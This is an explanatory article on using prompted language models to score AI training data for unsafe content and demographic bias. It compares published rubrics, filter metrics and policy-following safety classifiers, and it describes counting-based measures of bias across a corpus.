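# Scoring AI training data for bias and unsafe content with prompted language models

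## What it means to score training data, and the filters that came first

A large language model gains its abilities by learning to predict the text in a training corpus, a collection of documents that its developers gather mostly from the web. Most developers screen the corpus before training. Scoring training data means giving each document a number or label for how unsafe it is, or how biased against a group of people, so that a program can handle the document accordingly. Developers increasingly use a second language model to do the scoring, giving it the document and written instructions.

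*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one page that such a system had to judge, the caption to a photograph of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption states where the bodies of the three Black victims are and mentions that Americans used to buy such postcards as souvenirs. Below it is the website's standard invitation to register and comment. Deleting the page would remove true history from the corpus, but keeping it would leave in a description of murdered people with no condemnation nearby. Maini and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite it as a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Whichever option a developer prefers, they must first find the page among billions.

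### The corpus and the reasons for screening it

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built a corpus called C4 from it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). At the time, the archive was producing about 20 terabytes of text a month, most of it menus, error messages and gibberish. Cleaning one month's text left about 750 gigabytes. Corpora have since grown much larger. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one of five trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. This bulk text is pretraining data, from which a model learns language and general knowledge. Fine-tuning data comes later and is far smaller. It typically consists of questions with good answers, which shape how the finished model behaves.

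Safety is one reason to screen training data. The web holds graphic violence, pornography, encouragement to self-harm and working instructions for fraud. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) distinguish topical text, which discusses a harm neutrally, from toxic text, which promotes the harm or instructs people in it. An encyclopedia article on riots is topical, and the Duluth caption can fairly be read as topical too. They estimate that 2.1 to 4.1% of the pages in common web corpora are toxic and another 3.4 to 10.6% are topical. Developers could leave all of these pages in and train the model afterwards to refuse harmful requests, and many rely heavily on such training. Maini and colleagues object that it works only superficially and that unsafe material is very hard to remove from a model that has learned it. Developers still filter in late 2026. *Beam Model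 Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

Fairness is a separate concern, because a corpus free of gore and criminal advice can still leave a model biased against certain people. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that 73.2% of the emotionally coloured words in C4 paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model built on C4 also tended to favour Jewish people over Arab people when the researchers made it choose, for instance, whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The researchers did not show that the text caused this bias. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, follow earlier work in separating this sort of negative portrayal (representational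 harm) from the underrepresentation of a group (allocative harm). Reducing the first can worsen the second, since deleting hateful pages about a group may also delete much of what the corpus contains about that group.

### Addresses and word lists

The filter that needs the least computation checks a page's address without opening the page. UT1 is a set of address blocklists arranged by theme and used mainly by schools. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week, and its adult list held roughly 3.7 million records. The RefinedWeb developers combined a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address. They found that commonly used lists also blocked popular blogging platforms, which can host both harmless posts and racial abuse. Address lists are still used as a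 first pass. In the pipeline that *FLUX* (2026) describes, any document that matches UT1 is rejected, which removed 0.26% of the text. Three further checks for bad words in the address removed about 0.08% in total.

Word lists filter pages by their text. For C4, Raffel and colleagues removed any page that contained a word on a published list, regardless of the page's length or how the word was used. The list was Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). The stock-photo company called the choice of words subjective and had written the list to keep embarrassing terms out of its search suggestions and recommendations, a rather different task from deciding what a language model may learn from.

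The C4 rule can discard harmless pages and miss harmful ones. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found many instances of "bitch" in one collection of historical newspapers, all referring to a female dog or some other animal. The rule would discard all those pages. But it would not catch the sentence "They make lovely neighbours, but I would never let one of them handle money," which insults an entire people without using an obscene word. The rule can also miss unsafe advice. Mendu and colleagues list among their toxic pages one on how to vomit quickly and quietly, which can do harm without any obscene words.

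The C4 blocklist removed a lot of harmless text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* grouped 100,000 of the removed pages and found that only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law and politics. The list also removed text in some dialects of English far more often than in others. The paper advised against using blocklists to build web corpora.

Rule-based filters still had advantages. The RefinedWeb developers avoided machine-learned filters, except for language identification, because they feared adding new biases to the model. Anyone can also read a word list and work out why a page was removed, which most learned filters don't allow.

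### Profanity checkers and Perspective

Some profanity checkers are simply word lists. Zhou, in *Building a Better Profanity Detection Library with scikit-learn*, points to one with 32 entries and another that counts "suck" as profane. Zhou's own program, *profanity-check*, is a learned model. It counts the words in a text, ignores their order, and weights each word by how often it appeared in the offensive examples among 200,000 human-labelled texts. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that it was used to clean The Pile, an early open corpus. Because the model learns its weights from examples, the programmer doesn't have to list every bad word, but a word still carries the same weight in a threat as in a court report.

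Perspective API, the best known of the older tools, also uses a learned model rather than a fixed list. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free online service. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter pretraining data, and they name Google and DeepMind among the developers that have reported doing so.

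Jigsaw's Perspective API was an odd fit for scoring training data. Jigsaw designed it for comments, and it scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it may score only the introduction of a web page. Mendu and colleagues had to cut pages into pieces of 500 characters and keep the highest score. The scores are also easy to misread. They express the model's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are, which is not true of any real corpus. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a text is twice as bad as one at 0.4, or that 80% of readers would object. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a check in which a later version nearly halved the number of prompts labelled toxic in a standard test set.

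Perspective still runs as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, so it still reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

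### Classifiers built from language models

A prompted classifier is a general language model that labels or scores text by following instructions in its prompt, without further training. The scoring prompt is a reusable template that sets out the task, categories, scale and answer format, with a slot for the document. Its rubric explains what each score means. For example, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used Qwen 3 8B, an openly available model with about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to score every document in a training set from 0 to 5. A score of 0 meant the text was suitable for any audience, including children, and 5 meant it contained hate speech, violent threats or explicit instruction in illegal acts. Anyone who disagrees with that definition of harm can rewrite the rubric in an afternoon, whereas changing the definition behind Perspective would have required relabelling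 comments and retraining the model.

A fine-tuned classifier, by contrast, learns its task from labelled examples and outputs only a label or a score. Perspective is one example, and HarmFormer is a more recent one. Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer on 253,000 web pages to label text as safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm. It has 149 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Qwen 3 8B, so it takes much less compute to run.

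Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to flag unsafe chatbot prompts and replies. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes one whose training data includes 450,437 prompt-level examples and 361,460 reply-level examples. Some guard models, as Hartmann and colleagues note, also take their policy as a prompt, so they share the flexibility of a prompted classifier. But guard models are trained on conversations, and few web pages are written as requests.

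### How to tell whether a filter is any good

Suppose a filter checks 100 documents, of which 4 are truly harmful. This 4% share is the base rate, and it is near the top of the range that Mendu and colleagues estimated for toxic pages. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Truly harmless | 5 | 91 | 96 |
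| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, here 3 of 8, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.50 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so flagging everything does not give a filter a good F1. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags, here 5 of 96, or 5.2%.

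Most of what this filter removes is harmless, despite its false positive rate of 5.2%, because harmful documents are rare. Precision equals R × b / (R × b + F × (1 − b)), where b is the base rate of harmful documents, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. At a base rate of 4%, precision is 37.5%. On a test set in which half the documents are harmful, the same filter's precision would be about 94%. A precision figure therefore means little unless we know what share of the test documents were harmful.

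Real filters can do much worse than the invented one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a check on a small classifier that Maini and colleagues released. Re-examination of 975 documents that the classifier placed in its most severe class confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. The documents it misclassified were typically records of who owns a web address, chemical safety data sheets, and source code.

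Any filter that returns a score needs a threshold, the score at or above which a document counts as harmful. Users of Perspective often set it at 0.7, while Mendu and colleagues chose 0.4 for their web pages. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. If a stricter setting in the example flagged only 3 documents, 2 of them harmful, precision would rise to 67% and recall would fall to 50%. The choice depends on whether the developer worries more about missing harmful documents or flagging harmless ones. Maini and colleagues wanted to miss as little harm as possible, so they ran two classifiers and kept the higher score for each document, accepting more false alarms.

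A developer can also set two thresholds. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, gives a configuration in which Detoxify accepts texts scoring below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. An optional language model accepts or rejects the texts in between. In a cascade like this, a filter that needs little compute passes only the suspicious documents to one that needs more.

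### Who reads what

Cost determines most of the design. A large model with a good prompt could in principle score an entire pretraining corpus, but few developers would pay for it. Instead, they have the large model score a sample, then train a small model to imitate those scores, called teacher labels, and run the small model on everything else. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes how this was done for a compact Hindi model. Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters, scored a random 320,000 documents for toxicity and educational value on five-level scales. The developers judged it too expensive to run on the full corpus, so they trained several small classifiers on its scores and chose the best, Hindi-RoBERTa, to do the filtering.

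Fine-tuning data is small enough to run the large model on all of it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team behind Apertus, an open model, screened its instruction data. Volunteers labelled a sample, and the team used those labels to compare several classifiers. It chose one based on Qwen3-32B and used it to label the complete dataset.

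## Writing a prompt that scores unsafe content

A scoring prompt needs a task, categories and a scale. It also needs a rule for combining harms, because one document can contain several, and a rule for context, because a news report on a bombing and a guide to building bombs use many of the same words. Worked examples can show where the borderline is, and a fixed answer format lets a program read the result.

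Published prompts differ most in whether they score harms on one scale or several. Maini and colleagues rate every harm on one severity scale. Mendu and colleagues ask about five harms separately, and Arnett and colleagues grade prejudice and violence on five dimensions. The choice affects whether a filter can keep a page about suicide prevention while removing a page of racial stereotypes.

### A single scale

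Maini and colleagues tell the model to judge whether a text is suitable for the general public, including schools. Their rubric has six levels, and the table lists some of what falls under each.

| Score | Name | Some of what earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | No profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activity |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity, references to alcohol, casual mentions of stressful topics |
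| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults or sarcasm; mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer; brief mentions of politics, religion or controversy |
| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes without aggressive intent; non-graphic sexual content; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs; conspiracy theories; detailed references to illegal activity; encouragement of self-harm or violence |
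| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech and threats; promotion of illegal or harmful acts, or instruction in them; private information disclosed without consent |

The model must give the highest score that applies and must not add up points. A long, polite article with one slur therefore gets a 4, while an article with ten mild faults stays at 1 or 2. This suits a filter meant to miss as little as possible, because harmless text around a threat does not lower the score. The model also gives a reason of a few words, such as "financial advice". Maini and colleagues report that asking for the reason improves the scoring.

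The prompt contains one worked example, a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government. The prompt gives this sentence a 4 because it advocates an illegal act. But promotion of illegal acts belongs to level 5, and the model is supposed to choose the highest level that applies, so a model that followed the rubric would give the sentence a 5.

The prompt tells the model to understand the text's content, context and tone, but gives little other guidance on context. No scoring level makes an exception for history, news or medicine.

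### Three labels for each of five harms

Mendu and colleagues designed their Topical and Toxic Prompt around that missing exception. The model labels each page as safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. "Safe" means the page has nothing to do with that harm. An investigative report on misinformation, for example, would be topical for ideological harm and safe in the other four categories.

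Mendu and colleagues distinguish topical from toxic text by its purpose. A tutorial on ethical hacking is topical, and a detailed guide to financial fraud is toxic. Clinical guidelines for eating disorders are topical, while a community that promotes anorexia is toxic. When they need a single label for a text, they count it as toxic if it is labeled toxic in any category.

The design does not grade severity. A harassment campaign against one person and an endorsement of terrorism are both labeled toxic for hate and violence, so a developer cannot make the filter stricter or more lenient by moving a threshold. The developer can, however, treat the categories differently, for instance by removing toxic sexual pages and keeping toxic ideological ones for the model to learn from. The scale that Maini and colleagues use has an adjustable threshold, but a developer cannot apply it to one kind of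 harm alone.

### Four levels of prejudice and violence

Arnett and colleagues were preparing digitised books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. Their prompt defines six categories: discrimination based on race, gender or sex, religion, ability and origin, plus aggressive or violent content. They later merged race and origin, leaving five categories. None specifically covers self-harm or sexual content.

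The model scores every category on the same scale from 0 to 3. A text that mentions stereotypes or violence in an objective way gets 0. Prejudice gets 1 if it is implied, and 2 if the writer states it clearly but without aggression or any attempt to promote it. Overt promotion of hatred, calls for violence and persuasive stereotyping get 3. Arnett and colleagues also tell the model to judge implicit bias and disregard how much vulgar language the text contains.

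They chose four levels by judgement rather than measurement, because a yes-or-no label would lose too much detail and they thought a longer scale would be hard to explain to a language model. For each of the six categories, the model gives a score and a reasoned explanation with specific examples. This makes twelve fields, compared with two in *Safety Pretraining*.

The scores are then added up. A text with a total of 0 to 3, and no single score above 2, goes into the corpus unchanged. If the total is 4 to 6, or is a total of 3 from a single score, a language model writes a content warning for the text. If the total is 7 or more, a language model rewrites the text. *Detoxifying the Commons*, the team's own summary of the project, reports that about 1% needed rewriting.

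These totals are lenient. A passage that openly promotes hatred of one race and scores 0 on the other dimensions totals 3, so it stays in the corpus with a warning. A passage that scores 3 on two dimensions totals only 6. On the scale that Maini and colleagues use, either passage would get a 5. Arnett and colleagues argue that the leniency is justified because public-domain text is scarce and its historical character is worth preserving. They also expected both the language model and the small classifier trained on its labels to flag too much rather than too little.

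### One page under each rubric

The table applies the three rubrics to two pages. The first is an invented charity page on suicide prevention that explains how to support a friend in distress, mentions self-harm once, as a warning sign, and gives a helpline number. The second is a page on how to vomit quickly and quietly, which Mendu and colleagues list as toxic. Except for their label for the second page, the table's entries are readings of the published definitions, not model output.

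| Rubric | Suicide-prevention page | Page on vomiting quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 3, for a brief mention of self-harm | 5, for instruction in a harmful act |
| Mendu and colleagues | Topical for self-inflicted harm, safe otherwise | Toxic for self-inflicted harm |
| Arnett and colleagues | 0 throughout, if the treatment is objective | Probably 0 throughout, since no category fits |

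Whether the charity's page is kept depends on the filter. Maini and colleagues built one training set only from pages that scored 0, which would exclude this page and most others that say how to help a suicidal friend. They also had a language model rewrite unsafe pages in an educational tone, so the advice might return in another form. A developer who removed only pages scoring 4 or 5 would keep the original. So would a filter that removes toxic pages and preserves topical ones, as Mendu and colleagues recommend, or one based on the totals that Arnett and colleagues use.

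The three projects would treat the page on vomiting differently. Maini and colleagues turn pages that score 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. Mendu and colleagues would remove the page. It would enter the corpus unchanged under the totals that Arnett and colleagues use. This is a minor flaw in a prompt for old newspapers, but anyone using the prompt on web pages would have to add categories first.

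A score of 3 describes the charity's page less well than "topical" does, because level 3 also covers ethnic stereotypes and non-graphic sexual content. No threshold on the single scale can keep the charity's page and remove the stereotypes. A developer who wants to do both needs separate categories or a rule that exempts neutral discussion.

### Where the scales go wrong

The scale from 0 to 5 measures at least four things at once: the tone of the writing, its topic, whether advice comes with a disclaimer, and whether the text is fit for children. Level 2 is the clearest example, since it would include a newspaper item that mentions the mayor's religion, a sarcastic film review, and a blog post that recommends paying off credit cards early. Training a language model on any of these seems unlikely to make it harmful. Most history books could not score 0, because that level allows no violence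 or reference to illegal activity.

The short reasons help somewhat, since a developer could, for instance, keep every page whose reason is "financial advice". But the model writes the reasons freely instead of choosing from a fixed list, and it names only the main issue. The strictness also makes more sense if the information returns through rewriting, as Maini and colleagues intended. A developer who borrowed the rubric and deleted everything that scored above 0 would lose a lot of ordinary writing for little gain in safety.

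Mendu and colleagues found a different weakness in their own prompt. The model often labels pages as toxic when they only report what one person or organisation said against another, with no intention of justifying it. The team attributes the prompt's weaker results on hate and violence to these pages. They also make up most of the false positives from HarmFormer, the small classifier trained on the prompt's labels.

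A model can confuse a report about hate speech with hate speech itself because the hateful words are the same in both, so it has to infer the page's purpose from the surrounding text. An explicit rule that quoted statements count as topical unless the page endorses them would probably help with straightforward journalism, but it would also apply to sites that spread hatred by quoting it at length without comment. Mendu and colleagues also note that their categories ignore local sensitivities. For instance, a page encouraging head massage may offend people in cultures where the head is sacred.

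On Arnett and colleagues' scale, a soup recipe and an objective account of a lynching both score 0. The filter keeps both, so filtering doesn't require different scores. But a developer couldn't use the scores to find neutral discussion of racism, whether to measure how much of it a corpus holds or to protect it from a later filter.

Even the human annotators had trouble with the rule on objective description. They gave a 1 for violence to a witness's account from an old newspaper that ends with the discovery of a child lying in a yard. Yet they noted that the text is not toxic and does not promote or incite violence, so it should be a 0 on the written scale.

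### How the teams refined their prompts

Maini and colleagues tested their prompt on 128 random pages from FineWeb, a large public corpus of filtered web text. They compared the scores from five small models with those from GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers. The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that the reviewers scored 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about home-made robotic sunglasses, with a joke about "a massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you". Its stated reason was a suggestion of self-harm and possible radiation exposure. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing illegal activity.

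Nothing in the rubric supports these mistakes, so it isn't clear that rewording it would have prevented them. The team responded by choosing a better model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

Mendu and colleagues wrote two prompts, one to find candidates and one to classify them. Harmful pages are rare, so experts reading random web pages would spend most of their time on harmless ones. The team therefore used the first prompt to have GPT-4 Omni flag any page with even a remote connection to one of the five harms. To test it, they searched for each of their topics on popular search engines and collected about 200 pages, and the model flagged all of them. They then ran the prompt on 1 million random pages from Common Crawl, and the model flagged about 50,000.

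The team sampled these candidates across topics and added some unrelated pages for variety. Two in-house experts independently labelled the resulting 491 pages. When the experts disagreed, the team discussed the page and tightened the guidelines. Agreement reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then revised the second prompt, the Topical and Toxic Prompt, over several rounds to improve its results on GPT-4 Omni.

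This is the most careful of the three procedures, but it has limits. A prompt that catches all 200 pages could still miss about 1.5% of similar pages, and pages found with an obvious search term are probably easier to recognise. Harmful pages that the first prompt missed had almost no chance of reaching the experts, so the final test cannot measure how many there were. Only 12 of the 491 pages are toxic for self-inflicted harm, which is too few to draw firm conclusions about the category where mistakes may matter most.

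Arnett and colleagues annotated only about 15 passages from historic American newspapers and adjusted the prompt until the model's scores resembled their own. They reserved a score of 3 for the most offensive content. Of the three models they compared, Llama 3.1 came closest to the human scores. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. No passage in their published human annotations scores above 0 for religion or ability, so they had no positive examples for checking those two parts of the prompt.

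A prompt refined on one model may not work on another. When Mendu and colleagues gave their finished prompt to an open reasoning model instead of GPT-4 Omni, recall on toxic pages fell from 79% to 3%. Anyone who copies a published prompt should test it on the model that will do the scoring.

### Starting from a written policy

Many organisations already have a written policy on harmful content, and it is tempting to paste it into the prompt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives advice on doing so for a model that applies whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI recommends writing the policy like a manual for moderators and not like an essay, in four parts:

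- instructions that say what the model must do and how it must answer
- definitions of the key terms
- criteria for what violates the policy and what does not
- four to six short examples close to the borderline, some on each side of it

The guide warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", and advises developers to say which rule takes priority when two conflict. There should be a way to send unclear cases to a human reviewer. In OpenAI's early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best, although the model can still give reasonable answers with a policy of about 10,000 tokens. The answer format should appear near the top and again just before the examples.

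Maini and colleagues' rubric falls short of this advice in places. It calls level 1 "generally appropriate" and separates its lower levels with words like "mild" and "minor", which two readers could easily apply differently. Its one example is unsafe, so the prompt includes no harmless text that looks dangerous. Such examples might have helped with the robotic sunglasses, though they may not help a model that finds crime in Christmas worksheets.

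OpenAI's guide includes a sample policy on spam with two features that the safety rubrics lack. First, it tells the model to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear. A team that wants to miss as little harm as possible would raise it instead. Second, it has separate labels for text that contains spam and for a user's request to produce it. Web pages need only the first label, but both are useful for fine-tuning data, because a developer may want to keep a harmful request that is followed by a good refusal.

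A constitution, or model specification, is harder to turn into a prompt. These documents set out principles that a company trains its models to follow, such as "be helpful" or "assume good intentions". The principles guide how a chatbot behaves but do not include a test for scoring documents, so the developer has to translate each one into something a reader could observe in a text, such as whether it gives working instructions for a crime.

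The principles may also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 user queries that force a trade-off between the principles in model specifications, and found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities. They studied how chatbots behave rather than how models score documents, but a scoring prompt copied from the same text would contain the same conflicts. OpenAI's advice to state which rule takes precedence is therefore worth following.

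Policies can cover more than toxicity. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that users define any undesirable behaviour or property, have a language model assess the training data for it, and then decide whether to filter. The proposal focuses on behaviour that could make advanced AI systems hard to control, and includes a simple code example but no results from a trained model.

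### Models trained to follow any policy

General language models are trained to follow all kinds of instructions. Since late 2025, several developers have released open models trained specifically to apply content policies. Like a fine-tuned classifier, such a model has had extra training in classification, but it still takes its definition of harm from the prompt, as a prompted classifier does.

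OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) announced two such models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a text, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a decision. An ordinary classifier instead has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled texts. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are open versions of an approach OpenAI developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. In training that tool, OpenAI rewarded the model when its judgements under a policy matched those of human experts.

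OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels for a task can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard at that task, and that the reasoning takes time and compute. It uses Safety Reasoner as a second step, after small classifiers that catch nearly everything in a risky domain. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

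It is unclear whether having the model write out its reasoning is worth the extra computation. OpenAI's guide says that requiring a rationale makes the model reason more carefully and catch nuances that a bare yes or no would miss. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atıl, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2026) tested current models on detecting toxicity and found that reasoning did not reliably help. Both can be true, since OpenAI recommends its models for nuanced or fast-changing harms and not for everyday insults. Atıl and colleagues also blame inconsistent definitions of toxicity for slow progress in the field. Using a policy-following model requires the developer to write down a definition, though it does not settle which definition is right.

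It is hard to tell whether a model follows the policy or relies on a general idea of what is harmful, because on most policies the two give the same answers. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Contradictory Example Training, in which a text that violates one policy can be acceptable under another. A model therefore cannot succeed by memorising which texts are bad. Zentropi, the company behind the work, applies the same thinking to its tests. According to *CoPE-B-A4B*, its documentation for a later model in the series, the test set shares no text or policy with the training data.

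The newest models no longer write out their reasoning. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes an emerging family of "decision models", which score a set of predefined answers instead of writing a reply word by word. PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi, reads a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for several categories at once, fast enough for live chat. But a developer who disagrees with a score has no explanation to inspect.

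Asking about several harms in one prompt again raises the choice between a single scale and separate categories. OpenAI found that each policy added to a prompt causes a small but meaningful drop in gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) attributes such losses to contamination, in which a model's answer on one policy affects its answer on another. Running the model once per policy avoids the problem but multiplies the computation needed. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1, an open model released in October 2026, to answer for all policies in one pass while keeping the answers independent. For the most sensitive decisions, the company still advises rerunning doubtful cases one policy at a time. On the company's own benchmark for following policies, CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, up from 0.634 for CoPE-B-A4B.

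Zentropi also changed how the model processes its instructions, which may matter more for training data than the benchmark does. Processing a 500-token policy again for each of a billion documents adds 500 billion tokens, a tenth of the RefinedWeb corpus. Zentropi's software processes a fixed policy once and reuses the result for every text that follows. The saving is largest when the policy is long and the texts are short, as with the chats and posts for which these companies built their models. Web pages are often much longer, so a developer would need to check both the saving and the accuracy on whole pages before using such a model on a corpus.

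## Writing a prompt that detects bias against groups

A scoring prompt for unsafe content can describe things a reader could point to in a text, such as a threat or working instructions for a fraud, but bias is often less definite. A stereotype can be politely worded, and a writer may repeat an ugly claim about a group in order to argue against it. Some bias isn't in any single text, because it comes from how often a corpus mentions a group and which words appear near those mentions.

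### Polite stereotypes and quoted prejudice

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two Reddit comments as examples. One counts as biased because it says that Arabs are rich because "they got arab money". The other, which complains that "they think every black person is a criminal", counts as unbiased because the writer is objecting to the prejudice. The unbiased comment contains the harsher claim, so a model that judged comments by their hostile words would get both wrong.

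Language models seem to judge bias partly by tone. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, gave 12 models scenarios that all contained a social bias and asked whether each was biased. In one set, each scenario answered a question about two people by making a biased assumption about one of them. Some questions were negative, such as who was not comfortable using the phone, and others were not, such as who was giving the other person a chance to learn how to use it. In every category of bias in the set, the models on average missed more bias when the question was not negative.

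Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters missed 10.9% of the biased scenarios, while the version with 1.5 billion missed 4.2%. But a model that called everything biased would have had a perfect score on this test, so the small model's lower miss rate may mostly reflect a tendency to label scenarios as biased.

Labels for bias can also depend on knowledge that is not in the text. In StereoSet, a widely used collection of stereotypes, a text that begins "My professor is a Hispanic man" counts as biased if the next sentence says that he came to the country illegally, and as unbiased if it says that he is a legal citizen. Either claim could be true of a particular professor, so telling them apart requires knowing which claims people commonly make about Hispanic men in the United States. A prompt for another country would need different knowledge.

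### Bias that no single document shows

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) distinguishes bias visible in a single passage, such as an explicit stereotype, from bias that appears only across a dataset. For example, "The engineer said he would review the code" is unobjectionable on its own, but if nearly every engineer in the corpus is a "he", a model may learn that engineers are men. No prompt that scores one document at a time could detect that pattern.

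Detecting it requires counting. Görge and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to draft lists of words for each group, and a human reviewer removed the unsuitable ones, such as "respected" from the list for old people. They then counted the words in a sample of 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. It contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female words. To express the imbalance as one number, they compare each group's share of the mentions with an equal share, add up the differences regardless of sign, and halve the total:

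score = ½ × Σ |group's share − 1 / number of groups|

Male words make up 71.6% of the gendered words and female words 28.4%. Each differs from 50% by 21.6 percentage points, so the score is 0.216. Balance would give 0, and a corpus with words for only one gender would give 0.5. The score for five religions is 0.41, with 16,725 Christian words and 377 Buddhist ones. Equal shares are a debatable target, since English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists. Görge and colleagues note that a developer could instead compare the counts with each group's share of the population.

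Such patterns matter because models appear to learn from them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's stereotypes correlate with how often the words involved occur together in its pretraining corpus, and that this correlation emerges early in training.

Imbalance across a corpus is much easier to measure than to repair. A count doesn't show which documents to remove, and deleting sentences about male engineers would be an odd way to correct the imbalance. Görge and colleagues instead edited the text, changing some of the male engineers to women. With a language model checking the results, this lowered the gender score from 0.216 to 0.080, and a human reviewer judged 77% of a sample of the decisions to be correct. For religion, where a simpler method swapped words without those checks, the reviewer approved only 6%.

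### Finding the group, then judging the regard

In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use prompts to judge individual sentences, then check the totals for imbalance. They argue that a news sentence about people "protesting racist white police officers" seems harmless by itself, but too many such sentences could promote a stereotype.

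Their method first finds the people a sentence mentions. They chose 97 keywords in ten classes, including nationality, religion and disability. Matching keywords alone would return a lot of irrelevant text, since "blind" also occurs in "blind date" and "Asian" in "Asian cuisine". So they wrote a short definition for each keyword and asked Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, whether the keyword in a given sentence refers to a person who fits the definition. The model briefly explains how the sentence uses the word and then answers yes, no or unsure, with unsure counted as no.

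In a second prompt, they ask what regard the sentence shows for that person. Positive regard covers good character, ability and achievement, while negative regard covers bad character, lack of ability and illegal acts. The answer is "neutral" if there is no clear effect. A smaller Mixtral model answers this prompt and gives the label before its justification, so the justification cannot improve the label.

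The team then trained two small classifiers to imitate the answers. The keyword classifier agreed only moderately with Mixtral, averaging 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. But people who labelled a few of the attributes agreed about as well with one another and with the models. The regard classifier reached an F1 of 0.91, or 0.82 on an average that gives rarer classes equal weight. The team had used two Mixtral models to check the test labels, so these scores mainly measure how well the classifier imitates Mixtral. They report no comparison with human judgements of regard.

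The team ran the classifiers on sentences from more than 3 million English documents in Common Crawl, with up to 100,000 sentences for each keyword. Among seven racial and ethnic groups, white people had the largest share of negative sentences, at over 20%. Writers in English often mention that someone is white only when race is part of the story, and the story may well be about racism, so this result doesn't prove that the web is most prejudiced against white people. One of the team's examples of a negative sentence reports an assault by three white men who made racist comments.

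To see what the negative sentences were about, the team looked for words typical of each group. Counting alone revealed little, since the top words for Arabs were mostly names such as "Palestinian" and "Iraqi". They therefore score each word by the smaller of two ratios:

score = min( p(word | group) / average across groups, p(regard | word, group) / average across regard labels )

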